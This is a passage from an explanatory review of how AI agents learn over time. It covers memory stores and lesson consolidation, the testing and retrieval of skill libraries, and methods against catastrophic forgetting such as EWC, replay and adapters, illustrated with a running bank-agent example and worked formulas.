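| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting gave the worst result, and deleting did much less harm than editing. Hiding the old lessons from the model helped a great deal, presumably because it otherwise builds new lessons on the mistakes in earlier ones. Even the best lessons lost some information from the original solutions.

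The researchers describe three ways a lesson can go wrong. The model may group cases that do not belong together, strip out the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fit a lesson too closely to a run of similar examples. At the bank, consolidation could shorten the card rule to "order replacement cards before other changes", which leaves out the lost card and the new address. In an online shopping test, a single bad workflow made the agent keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying the product. Removing that workflow raised the success rate.

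Stronger models reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. In another test on the puzzles, coding agents had full control of their own notes. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 28% and ended at 18%.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested seven published memory systems, including Mem0, ACE and Agent Workflow Memory. Each declined from its best score in at least one setting, but some decline from a peak is normal when scores vary by chance. The evidence against frequent rewriting is much stronger than the evidence against memory systems in general.

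### Agents copy their own mistakes

Keeping original records avoids rewriting, but the records may contain errors. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that retrieve past cases as examples. They found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a very similar output, whether or not the stored output was correct. If the system also saves the new output, any error spreads further.

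They compared four policies for adding cases, using three agents that mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples.

| Policy | Questions about health records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
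| Add only what matches the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that saved all their past work performed worse than agents that saved none. Saving only work that a model approved helped with health records but made the driving agent worse, so an unreliable check may not be enough. The strictest policy performed best every time, but it relied on known answers, which a bank would have for only some cases. An agent can also reach a correct outcome through a lucky mistake, which it could then copy in later work.

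Xiong and colleagues also tested a way to remove bad records. If the agent has used a record in f tasks and task m received a score of Φₘ, the system deletes the record once f exceeds a minimum and

(1/f) Σₘ Φₘ ≤ β

where β is the lowest acceptable average score. When accurate scores controlled both what the system added and what it deleted, this rule raised accuracy on health records from 38.9% to 42.7%. When a model supplied the scores, it lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the model's errors led the system to delete useful records.

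Deleting a faulty lesson may also not be enough. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty lesson shapes the agent's actions, and how the agent then derives the same lesson again from the record of those actions. Suppose a wrong rule has led the bank's agent to refuse courier deliveries for a month. If someone deletes the rule, the agent could read the month's records, conclude that the bank does not offer courier deliveries, and write the rule again.

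### Interference between old and new lessons

Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that using an external store moves the problem of forgetting from weight updates to retrieval. The store does not overwrite old lessons when it adds new ones, but only a few lessons fit into each search result, so old and new ones compete for places.

They tested this with pairs of tasks, A and B. Forward transfer is the change in the agent's score on B from having learned A first. Backward transfer is the change in its score on A from learning B afterwards:

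Forward transfer = score on B after A and B − score on B after B alone

Backward transfer = score on A after A and B − score on A after A alone

In a simulated household, task A was to put an object somewhere, and task B was to clean the object before putting it there. The agent learned from 200 examples of each, and the researchers then tested it on 100 new ones. When the store held complete records of past attempts, learning A first reduced the score on B from 80.5% to 71.0%. The agent would find a record of a similar-looking task that skipped the cleaning. Most of the drop came from cases the agent could not solve without memory, where the success rate fell by 26 points. When the store held short general lessons, learning A first raised the score on B from 65.5% to 72.0%.

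The general lessons were therefore safer to carry over to a new task, but in the end the two stores did about equally well. The complete records did far better when the agent had seen only one kind of task.

In a second simulated environment, Hu and colleagues found that an agent could forget even when nothing was deleted. When each lesson was filed separately, the agent's score on A fell by 10 points after it learned B. The store had filled up with nearly identical lessons about searching for objects, which crowded older lessons out of the retrieved results. Filing all the lessons from an episode as one entry prevented the drop. The study used two environments and two runs per condition, so its smaller differences may be due to chance.

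In the bank's memory store, a thousand notes about routine address changes could bury the one rule about lost cards. To detect this, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends tracking where useful lessons rank in search results and how often agents use them, then comparing both measures with those from a store that no longer changes.

Lessons can also become outdated. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes two abilities that a memory system needs. Plasticity is the ability to adopt a lasting change, such as the bank's decision on day sixty to require the new address before a card order. Stability is the ability to keep an established rule when new evidence reflects only a temporary problem, such as an outage in the card system. A single failed order looks the same in both cases, so the agent needs the error message, the date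 or a notice from the bank to tell them apart.

### Keeping the evidence behind a lesson

The studies seem to disagree about whether a store should hold full records or general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues got better results from records, while Hu and colleagues found that lessons carried over better to new tasks. Much of the difference may come from how the tasks and stores changed. Records are most useful when a similar case returns, while general lessons are most useful when the next task differs. Hu and colleagues also wrote each lesson from a single episode and never rewrote it.

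A store can keep both the lesson and the record it came from. If the card rule links to the original conversation and the colleague's correction, someone can later check its conditions or rewrite it from the evidence. ReasoningBank stores the original trajectory next to its lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou save only trajectories and outcomes, and a model uses them to write fresh guidance for each task. Of the designs they compared, theirs had the highest overall success on new tasks and the lowest average cost in model calls. A bank that keeps full conversations also keeps more personal data about its customers.

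Consolidation can work when new cases keep confirming a lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an agent's note about using a desk lamp. Tasks with different objects supported the note until listing the objects was no longer necessary, while details of an ordinary task with a remote control faded from memory. These examples were selected, so they show that useful consolidation can happen but not how often it does.

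*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes KEEL, a system that requires evidence for anything it saves. Every lesson must cite a failed test, and it may recommend a remedy only if there is direct evidence of what caused the failure. On 166 tasks in 20 series of related work, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63.9% with these lessons alone, compared with 44.0% without memory. The full system, which also stores skills, reached 65.7% but raised the cost per task from $0.19 to $0.80.

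The same system lowered the score of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning, from 37.3% to 28.9%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the model may have struggled to interpret the test results and to apply the lessons. They propose having a stronger model analyze the evidence, which might let a cheaper one do the work.

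## Skill libraries and how new skills are checked

The rule about ordering the card first covers one decision in a longer job. The agent also must confirm the customer's identity, block the old card, choose a branch and check that the new details are correct. A harness can store the whole procedure as a skill. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure of limited scope that covers when to act, how to do the work, what can go wrong and how to tell when it is finished. A tool provides only an operation, such as the function that orders a card.

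Skills differ from remembered lessons mainly in how an agent can use them. If part of a skill is code, the agent can run it. One skill can also reuse another, as when the skill for lost cards uses the one for confirming identity. Because a skill covers a whole task, the bank can test it by having the agent do the task and checking the result. The distinction is not sharp, since a detailed lesson can work like a short skill.

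### From Minecraft programs to skill files

Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, stored its skills as programs. It used GPT-4 to write a program for a task such as making a pickaxe, ran the program in the game, and used GPT-4 to revise it based on error messages and the results in the game. A separate GPT-4 call was used to check whether the task was complete. If it was, Voyager saved the program with a description used to find it later. New programs could call old ones, so the agent could build complicated skills from simple ones.

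Current agents mostly use skill files, a format that Anthropic introduced. According to *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), it is now an open specification that a range of agent tools support. Each skill is a folder with an instruction file and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference documents. The bank's instruction file might look like this:

```
name: replace-lost-card
description: Use when a customer has lost a debit card,
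  even if other details are changing too.

1. Confirm the customer's identity.
2. Run check_recent.py to list recent account changes.
3. If the address or password changed in the last ten days,
   stop and call the fraud team.
4. Block the old card and order a new one for branch pickup.
5. Only then change the address.
6. Check that the order and the new address are both correct.
```

When the agent starts, the harness gives the model only each skill's name and description. It loads a skill's full instructions when the model selects that skill (*Agent Skills*, 2026). A large library therefore takes up little of the context window, but the model has to recognize the right skill from a line or two of text.

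Public skills are usually less like programs than Voyager's skills were. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills, probably with some duplicates. Of the 767,430 they could download, 60% consisted of a single instruction file. A model has to interpret such a file each time it uses the skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions.

### How SkillCommit tests a skill before saving it

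Skills written from experience can be wrong in the same ways as lessons, and merging them can remove the conditions that made them work. He and Yang (2026), in *SkillCommit*, describe a system that keeps each experience as a separate patch, meaning advice for one case, and generalizes only if the result still works on every case it covers. When the agent fails a practice task, the system follows these steps:

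1. A teacher model receives the failed attempt and the correct answer. It works out a successful attempt, finds the first decisive difference and writes a patch. The system discards any patch that gives away the answer.
2. The agent repeats the task with only the patch to help. If it fails again, the system revises the patch, with up to three attempts in all. This produced a working patch for 88% of failed tasks.
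3. The system looks up as many as four existing skills with similar descriptions. The agent tries the new case with an old skill, and some of the old skill's cases with the new patch.
4. If enough of these attempts succeed, and a model judges that both fixes work in the same way, the model writes a broader skill. The skill states when to use it, what to do and when to avoid it.
5. The agent retries every case that the broader skill is meant to cover. If all of them succeed, the system saves the skill. If only some do, it can limit the skill to those cases and test it again. Otherwise it rejects the skill and keeps the patches.

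Step 3 uses a compatibility score. For an old skill with n sample cases, the score is

C = (s + t₁ + … + tₙ) / (1 + n)

where s is 1 if the old skill solves the new case and 0 if it doesn't, and each t is 1 or 0 depending on whether the new patch solves that old case. Suppose the bank's lost-card skill solves a new case about a damaged card, and the new patch solves one of two old lost-card cases. The score is then 2/3, which just meets the threshold that He and Yang used for four of their six sets of tasks.

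If no existing skill is compatible, the system looks for a group of leftover patches to combine. One patch in the group must solve the cases of all the others. Similar wording is not enough, because two patches on the same topic can call for opposite actions.

In one logged example, about the rules for signing basketball players under a salary cap, the system tried to extend a skill to cover seven cases. Its three versions solved five, six and four of them. The system limited the second version to the six cases it had solved, retested it on those and saved it as a separate skill, leaving the original unchanged.

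### What the checks achieved

He and Yang tested SkillCommit on airline rules, basketball contracts, two kinds of legal question, logic puzzles and ciphers. The system built a skill library for each task type from practice cases, then froze it before the test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 68.2% without skills and 87.8% with them, while the best rival system reached 73.7%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose from 47.3% to 77.3%, while the best rival system with that model reached 49.2%. With He and Yang's versions of ReasoningBank and ACE, both models did worse on average than with no stored experience.

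Much of SkillCommit's advantage came from avoiding new errors. On the airline questions, SkillCommit and ExpeL each corrected 24 of DeepSeek's 28 mistakes. But ExpeL also made the model fail eight questions it had previously answered correctly, while SkillCommit caused no such failures.

On the basketball questions, the model scored 28.9% without skills and 71.1% with the full system. Accuracy fell to 48.9% when the researchers removed the final check on merged skills, and to 42.2% when they removed the compatibility test. There were only 45 questions, but the drops amount to 10 and 13 fewer correct answers. The system kept its library small, reducing 61 patches to seven skills and 15 leftover patches. Building the library took 7.7 million tokens, more than ExpeL's 5.0 million but about half of ACE's 14.5 million.

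A patch can still pass its first test by luck. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a case anyway, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three useless patches will pass. Later checks on other cases should catch many of these patches. He and Yang did not report how much the results vary between runs.

The method also requires knowing the correct answers and being able to repeat a task as often as necessary. The bank can't repeat a real customer's lost-card request, so it would need a test copy of its systems, with realistic accounts and the same rules about address changes.

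### Revising and retiring skills

A skill that passed every test can become wrong when the bank changes its rules. KEEL, an evidence-based system by Fan and colleagues, tracks individual claims within a skill. A claim starts as a draft or as provisional, and is confirmed when the agent uses it in a later task and passes the relevant checks. If there is direct evidence against a claim, KEEL hides it from the agent. It adds the corrected version as a new claim and keeps the old one on record but out of use.

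This approach would work well when the bank reverses its card rule on day sixty. A failed order with a clear error message would be evidence against the claim that the card comes first. The system could replace that claim without changing the steps for confirming identity.

KEEL did no better than the benchmark's own method of creating skills on the first task in each of Fan and colleagues' test series, when it had nothing to learn from yet. On the second to eighth tasks, it scored an average of 11.9 percentage points higher than agents without stored knowledge and 6.2 points higher than the benchmark's method. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain, from 59.6% to 65.7%, was much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6's.

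*Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites skills while it practices. After a failure, a model identifies the skill most responsible and changes its instructions or code. If a skill's success rate has fallen below a set level after enough uses, the system redesigns it or creates a new one. A model generates a test for each change, and the system undoes changes that fail.

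*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) separates the system's knowledge from the agent's instructions. One model keeps a wiki of recurring problems, successful strategies and earlier proposals, including rejected ones. Another model uses the wiki to propose one change to a skill at a time. The system keeps the change only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks, but it never deletes the lessons from failed proposals from the wiki.

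In a simulated household, for example, an agent kept picking up objects and putting them back. The system first proposed a skill about acting with a goal in mind, but rejected it because it did not help. It recorded the failure and then proposed a more specific rule, never to return an object to the place it came from, which passed. Across the models tested, the system accepted an average of only two or three of its eight proposals.

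| System | What changes | Test before keeping a change | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillCommit | Patches, which it merges into skills | Every case the merged skill covers must still work | 68.2% to 87.8%, average of six sets of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| WikiSkill | A wiki, and skills based on it | The score on separate tasks must rise | 49.5% to 68.1%, average of five benchmarks, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
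| Memento-Skills | Instructions and code in skill folders | The skill must pass a generated test | 52.3% to 66.0% on GAIA, and 17.9% to 38.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Flash |

The gains are not directly comparable. For Memento-Skills, the lower figures come from a version of the same system that could not rewrite its skills, so they don't show how the model would do without any skills. Skills were also easier to reuse on Humanity's Last Exam than on GAIA. The exam's questions fall into subjects, and skills from one biology question often helped with another, while GAIA's questions are so varied that most skills learned in practice were never used in the test.

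The wiki accounted for much of WikiSkill's gain. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 40.4% across four benchmarks without skills, 48.7% with skills written without the wiki, and 63.7% with the full system. This suggests that a record of failed revisions is useful even after the revisions themselves are discarded.

All three systems used known answers during practice, but Microsoft's *EvoLib* does not use them. It extracts skills and insights from a model's own attempts, merges similar ones, and gives more weight to those that help with later tasks or lead to other useful knowledge. Microsoft reports that EvoLib outperforms leading memory systems on mathematics, coding and interactive tasks.

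### Expert-written and self-written skills

Li and colleagues measured how much good skills help on 87 tasks, ranging from financial analysis to laboratory work. Contributors supplied skills for each type of task, and a program checked the results. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, these skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, where models already have a lot of relevant training.

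The researchers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills of above-average quality, so the result shows what good skills can do on suitable tasks. A typical public skill would probably help less.

For three of the agents, Li and colleagues also had models write their own skills. In one session, a model read the task and wrote skills for it but was told not to solve it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with those skills.

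| Agent | Change with expert-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

*SoK* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the benchmark showed a loss of only 1.3 points. Li and colleagues examined the newer runs and found that agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, and that some of the skills contained errors stated with confidence. In some runs, writing the skills also interfered with the main task.

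These results are weak evidence against learning skills from experience, because the models wrote their skills before anyone had attempted the task and without any feedback. The expert-written skills contained details that a model could hardly guess, such as which data source to use and how to handle its quirks.

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model derive skills from five records of earlier attempts, and varied how many of those attempts had succeeded. On a set of command-line tasks, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time without skills, 75.5% with skills drawn from five successes, and 51.6% with skills drawn from five failures.

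The skill writer also needed labels showing which attempts had worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate was 50.0% without skills. It rose to 74.6% with skills written from labelled records of three successes and two failures, but fell to 40.0% when the records were unlabelled. An agent can therefore write useful skills for itself if it gets reliable feedback on whether its attempts worked.

Jiang and colleagues also compared skills with cleaned-up records of the same attempts. Across all the mixtures, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills, 55.9% with the records and 59.1% with neither. The advantage of skills over the records has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 11.4 percentage points. When skills helped, they usually did so by giving the agent a dependable order of steps. Their main effect was to supply a missing fact in only 4.5% of cases.

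### How a relevant skill can cause a failure

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that the agent would have avoided without a particular skill. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same task with the skill, without any skill, and with similar public skills. When the run with the skill failed and another succeeded, they compared the two records to find out why. They also looked for successful runs in which the skill had at least doubled the time or the number of tokens.

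The researchers confirmed 125 failures and 182 cases of wasted effort. These are collected examples, so they don't show how often skills do harm. Chance can also produce pairs of runs in which an agent fails with a skill and succeeds without it. If the agent solves a task half the time and the skill has no effect, this will happen in a quarter of all pairs. The researchers removed doubtful cases and inspected the rest by hand, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not exclude it.

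Only two of the 125 failures came from using a skill on the wrong kind of task. In 86, the skill was on the right topic but led the agent to get part of the task wrong or leave it out. One task was to report net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the skill, the agent calculated the ratio but did not multiply it by 100, so every value was 100 times too small. Another task was to write a program with adjustable search and model settings. The skill's example covered only the search settings, and the agent left out the model settings. Another 24 failures happened because the agent put a correct-looking file in the wrong place.

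In 67 of the 182 cases of wasted effort, the agent spent too long on tests and checklists after finishing the main work. In 43, the skill's text made each call to the model much more expensive. Li and colleagues found a related pattern, with compact skills raising success by 19.0 points and the longest, most comprehensive ones raising it by just 0.7.

A skill that works in one setting can also fail in another that looks the same. Without its third step, the bank's lost-card skill would work for a customer who has moved, but not for one whose address a thief changed yesterday. Both customers would report a missing card and a wrong address on the account. The skill would work for the first customer because the request is genuine, but nobody thought to write that down as a condition.

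Skills can also depend on unwritten conditions about the computer or the model. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) lists assumptions about the local environment among the reasons public skills fail. Tang and colleagues found that spreadsheet skills written by a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, raised its own score from 14.6% to 21.1% but lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skills included workarounds, such as writing commands on a single line, that helped the small model avoid errors but kept the stronger one from writing complete programs.

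Replaying old cases would catch some of these faults. The version without the third step would fail only if the bank's test cases included a thief's address change. He and Yang acknowledge that their checks cover the cases the system has seen, not everything the skill's description allows. Skills also need new tests when the bank changes its model, since a skill that works with one model may not work with another.

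### Choosing from a growing library

A correct skill helps only if the agent finds and uses it. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 public skills and tested Claude Opus 4.6 under increasingly realistic conditions. They used 84 SkillsBench tasks, which came with tailored skills.

| Skills available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
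| Tailored skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| Tailored skills, loaded if the agent chose to | 51.2% |
| Tailored skills mixed with other skills | 43.5% |
| Five that the agent found in a collection including the tailored ones | 40.1% |
| Five that the agent found in a collection without the tailored ones | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Adding a few irrelevant skills hurt performance more than making the agent search the whole collection. The agent loaded all of the tailored skills in 49% of attempts when only those were available, but in 31% when other skills were mixed in. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, did slightly worse with general, publicly available skills than with none.

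Jiang and colleagues found that a larger library did not necessarily reduce success. They gave agents between 5 and 100 skills, always including the ones meant for the task. As the library grew, the share of opened skills that were the intended ones fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the success rate went from 36.4% to 39.3%. Agents often opened several skills, and related ones could also be useful. Even the smallest library contained irrelevant skills, so success may already have dropped, as it did when Liu and colleagues first added some. The two studies' success rates are not comparable because SkillsBench's tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes.

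Choosing the right skill is harder when a library contains many similar ones. In a separate test by Jiang and colleagues, software ranked 100 skills by how well they matched a task. Its first choice was correct 93% of the time when the other skills were dissimilar, but only 53% when they were similar. The bank would have this difficulty because its library would fill up with similar skills about cards, addresses and fraud.

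One remedy is to train the search to find skills that work for a request, instead of skills described in similar words. Zhou and colleagues generated requests that a skill suited and requests that sounded related but needed something else, then trained a search model to distinguish them. The model ranked the right skill first 60% of the time, up from 54% before training, but the share of tasks solved rose only from 79% to 80%.

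Liu and colleagues had more success by adapting skills after finding them. The agent explored the task, then rewrote the retrieved skills to fit it before the final attempt. On a general test of command-line work, searching for and adapting skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 57.7% to 65.5%. The method helped less when the collection contained nothing relevant to adapt.

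## Why changing a model's weights makes it forget

An agent with a large skill library can fail because it opens the wrong skill. It doesn't have to search for a lesson stored in its model's weights, but fine-tuning on corrected card cases also changes weights that the model needs for foreign transfers, mortgages and ordinary conversation.

### A worked example with two weights

Most weights in a neural network contribute to many abilities. Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are, and calculates the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss rises or falls with each weight. Each step of gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If a bank's model is trained only on questions about lost cards, the gradient reflects only errors on those questions, not any damage to the model's answers about foreign transfers.

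A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show the effect. Let task A stand for foreign transfers and task B for lost cards, with these losses:

L_A = (w₁ − 1)²

L_B = (w₁ + w₂)²

Suppose earlier training left the weights at (1, 0), where the model has a loss of 0 on task A and 1 on task B. The bank now trains it on B alone. The slope of L_B with respect to each weight is 2(w₁ + w₂), so both weights fall by the same amount at every step. With a step size of 0.1, training goes as follows.

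| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.32 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.54 | −0.46 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| End | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model has learned B and partly forgotten A. But the weights (1, −1) would give a loss of 0 on both tasks, and the model could have reached them by changing only w₂. Gradient descent changed w₁ too, because lowering w₁ reduces the loss on B just as much as lowering w₂.

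Large networks probably have many settings of the weights that work for both the old task and the new one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that many settings of the weights give the same performance, so a network with more weights than it needs is likely to have a solution for the new task close to its solution for the old one. Training needs some information about the old task to find that solution.

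### Elastic weight consolidation

One way to supply that information is to penalize changes to w₁. The bank would then minimize

(w₁ + w₂)² + k(w₁ − 1)²

where k is any positive number. Neither term can be negative, so the minimum is where both are zero, which happens only at (1, −1). The old ability can still suffer along the way. With k = 1 and the same step size, w₁ slips to about 0.70 in the first three steps before the penalty brings it back to 1.

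The penalty works because it applies only to the weight that task A uses. If the bank penalized changes to both weights equally, with k = 1, training would end at (2/3, −1/3) with a loss of 1/9 on each task, so the model would forget some of A without fully learning B.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues turned this idea into a method called elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. After training on task A, it estimates how important each weight is to A. During training on task B, it minimizes

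L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θᵢ* is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, an entry in the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum, it equals the curvature of the old loss, or how sharply that loss rises when the weight moves. In the two-weight example, the curvature of L_A is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so the EWC penalty is λ(w₁ − 1)², which is the earlier penalty with k = λ. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that matter more.

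They tested EWC on a series of handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the next task properly, as in the example. With EWC, it did well on both old and new tasks. In a second test, an agent learned ten Atari games in turn, scoring at most 1 per game, for human-level play. Its total stayed below 1 with plain training, but with EWC it learned to play several games. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, which confirmed on digit tasks that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

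EWC penalizes changes to each weight separately, which can make it too strict. If task A depended only on the sum of two weights, one could rise while the other fell by the same amount without harming performance on the task, but EWC would still penalize both changes.

EWC also takes a lot of memory for a large model. At two bytes per number, a model with 100 billion weights occupies 200 GB, and EWC adds another 400 GB to store each weight's old value and importance. Estimating the importance also requires data from the old tasks. A bank that fine-tunes another company's open model usually doesn't have the original training data, so it would have to use substitute text and could leave some abilities unprotected.

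### Replaying old data

With k = 1, the penalty in the example equals the loss on task A, so minimizing the total is the same as training on both tasks at once. Replay does this directly by mixing examples from earlier tasks into the new training data. It measures the old loss at the current weights on real examples, whereas EWC only approximates that loss near the old weights.

Including a small amount of old data in fine-tuning can greatly reduce forgetting. *Frozen in Time* (2026) describes a model trained on simulations of many physical systems that forgot some of them during fine-tuning. Within five passes through the new data, its average errors on acoustic simulations grew to between 4.6 and 14.6 times their previous size. The researchers later fine-tuned it on measurements of real flow around a cylinder. When earlier simulations of the same kind of flow made up 1% of the training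 data, the model recovered more than 65% of the performance it otherwise lost on those simulations.

Other tasks need more replay. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) compared different amounts for models that predict the airflow around cars. Replaying a tenth of the old training cases reduced errors on old designs by 16% to 21% compared with no replay. Replaying half reduced errors by 30% to 35%, and replaying all of them by 36% to 42%. Choosing a varied tenth instead of a random one increased the reduction by only one or two percentage points.

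The protection lasts only while the old examples stay in the training data. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks in turn, with 500,000 training steps on each. One type of agent trained from a store of its last million experiences and remembered an earlier task as long as the store contained enough examples of it. The other two types began to forget earlier tasks after switching to a new one.

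Replay takes little storage for small models. *ProDER* (2025), a study of fault prediction in power grids, stored 363 examples in less than a megabyte. A language model may have learned from trillions of tokens, and its developer may not release them. Even with full access, the bank would have to choose what to replay. If it fine-tuned on 10 million tokens and added 1% as much old data, it could include about 100,000 old tokens, roughly the length of a novel. That is enough to cover foreign transfers but not every language, subject and programming tool the model has learned. Privacy rules may also require the bank to delete old customer conversations. Some replay methods for language models, such as the one in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), store only the old prompts because the model writes new answers during training.

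Another possibility is to recover old examples from the weights themselves. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024) starts with random images, adjusts them until they are consistent with the trained weights, and uses the results for replay. This improved several existing methods on image tasks. The networks were small and of a restricted mathematical type, so the result does not show that the method would work on a large language model. Such recovery also means that deleting the training data may not be enough to remove it from a model, which would be a concern for a bank.

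### Separate weights for new tasks

A third approach is to freeze the weights that the old task needs and train others. In the two-weight example, freezing w₁ and training w₂ leads directly to (1, −1). In practice, developers often freeze the whole original model and train a small set of new weights, called an adapter, for each task. The bank could have one adapter for cards and another for mortgages, and training the second would leave the first unchanged.

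Adapters suit large models because the bank doesn't need the original training data and each adapter takes little storage. But the number of adapters grows with the number of tasks, and the software has to choose the right one for each request. For example, a customer's report of a missing card and a wrong address could require the card adapter or the fraud adapter. Keeping the adapters separate also prevents later practice in one task from improving another.

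*One Adapter, One Pass* (2026) tested whether separate adapters are worthwhile for image classification. One shared adapter, trained with measures to limit forgetting, was more accurate on all three benchmarks than the systems with separate adapters. One of those systems had to run the model T + 1 times for each image after learning T tasks, and used about 11 times as much energy as the shared adapter. The study concludes that separate adapters help only when the tasks are clearly distinct.

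| Approach | What it keeps | Main cost for a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Old weights and an importance value for each | Two extra numbers per weight, and old data to estimate importance |
| Replay | Examples of earlier tasks | Access to the data, and a sample that covers everything worth keeping |
| Separate weights | An adapter for each task | Choosing the right adapter, and less sharing between tasks |

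### How researchers measure forgetting

To measure forgetting, researchers test a model on every task after each stage of training. Let a(t, i) be its score on task i after training on tasks 1 to t, and let a(0, i) be its score before any of this training. Suppose the bank trains its model on cards, then transfers, then mortgages, and gets these success rates.

| After training on | Cards | Transfers | Mortgages |
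|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Cards | 90% | 45% | 22% |
| Transfers | 70% | 85% | 25% |
| Mortgages | 74% | 89% | 80% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

Average accuracy = (1/T) Σᵢ a(T, i) = (74 + 89 + 80)/3 = 81%

With more than two tasks, backward transfer is the average change in the earlier ones since the model learned them:

Backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ [a(T, i) − a(i, i)] = (−16 + 4)/2 = −6 points

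The sum covers every task except the last. A negative result means the model has forgotten something, and a positive one means later training improved earlier abilities.

Forgetting counts only the losses, measured from the best earlier score on each task:

Forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ max(0, bestᵢ − a(T, i)) = (16 + 0)/2 = 8 points

It exceeds the 6-point drop in backward transfer because the improvement in transfers doesn't offset the loss in cards. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), about software that outlines parts of the heart in ultrasound images, uses a similar calculation during training. After each pass through the data, the system adjusts the strength of replay based on how much it has forgotten.

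Forward transfer is the benefit to a task from training on the tasks before it:

Forward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ [a(i − 1, i) − a(0, i)] = (15 + 5)/2 = 10 points

This sum leaves out the first task. The parking agents showed a little forward transfer, because training on perpendicular parking improved their diagonal parking before they had practiced it. Studies define forward transfer differently, so their figures are often not comparable. Hu and colleagues, for example, measured it by comparing scores on the second task after the agent had trained on it.

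All four measures are averages and can hide changes that matter to customers. If an update fixes 5% of card cases and breaks another 5%, backward transfer is zero, but one customer in 20 now gets a wrong result in a case the old model handled correctly.

A model can also score low on an old task while still having the knowledge it needs. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on series of classification tasks, including sorting questions from bank customers. They then retrained only each model's output head, the final part that turns internal features into an answer. For methods that used replay or distillation (training a model to imitate another model's outputs), this closed 96% to 99% of the gap to a model trained on all the tasks together. For plain fine-tuning, it closed about three quarters. Much of the apparent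 forgetting was therefore a mismatch between the head and knowledge that the model still had. However, retraining the head requires examples of the old tasks, and customers would get wrong answers until it was done.

### Stability and plasticity

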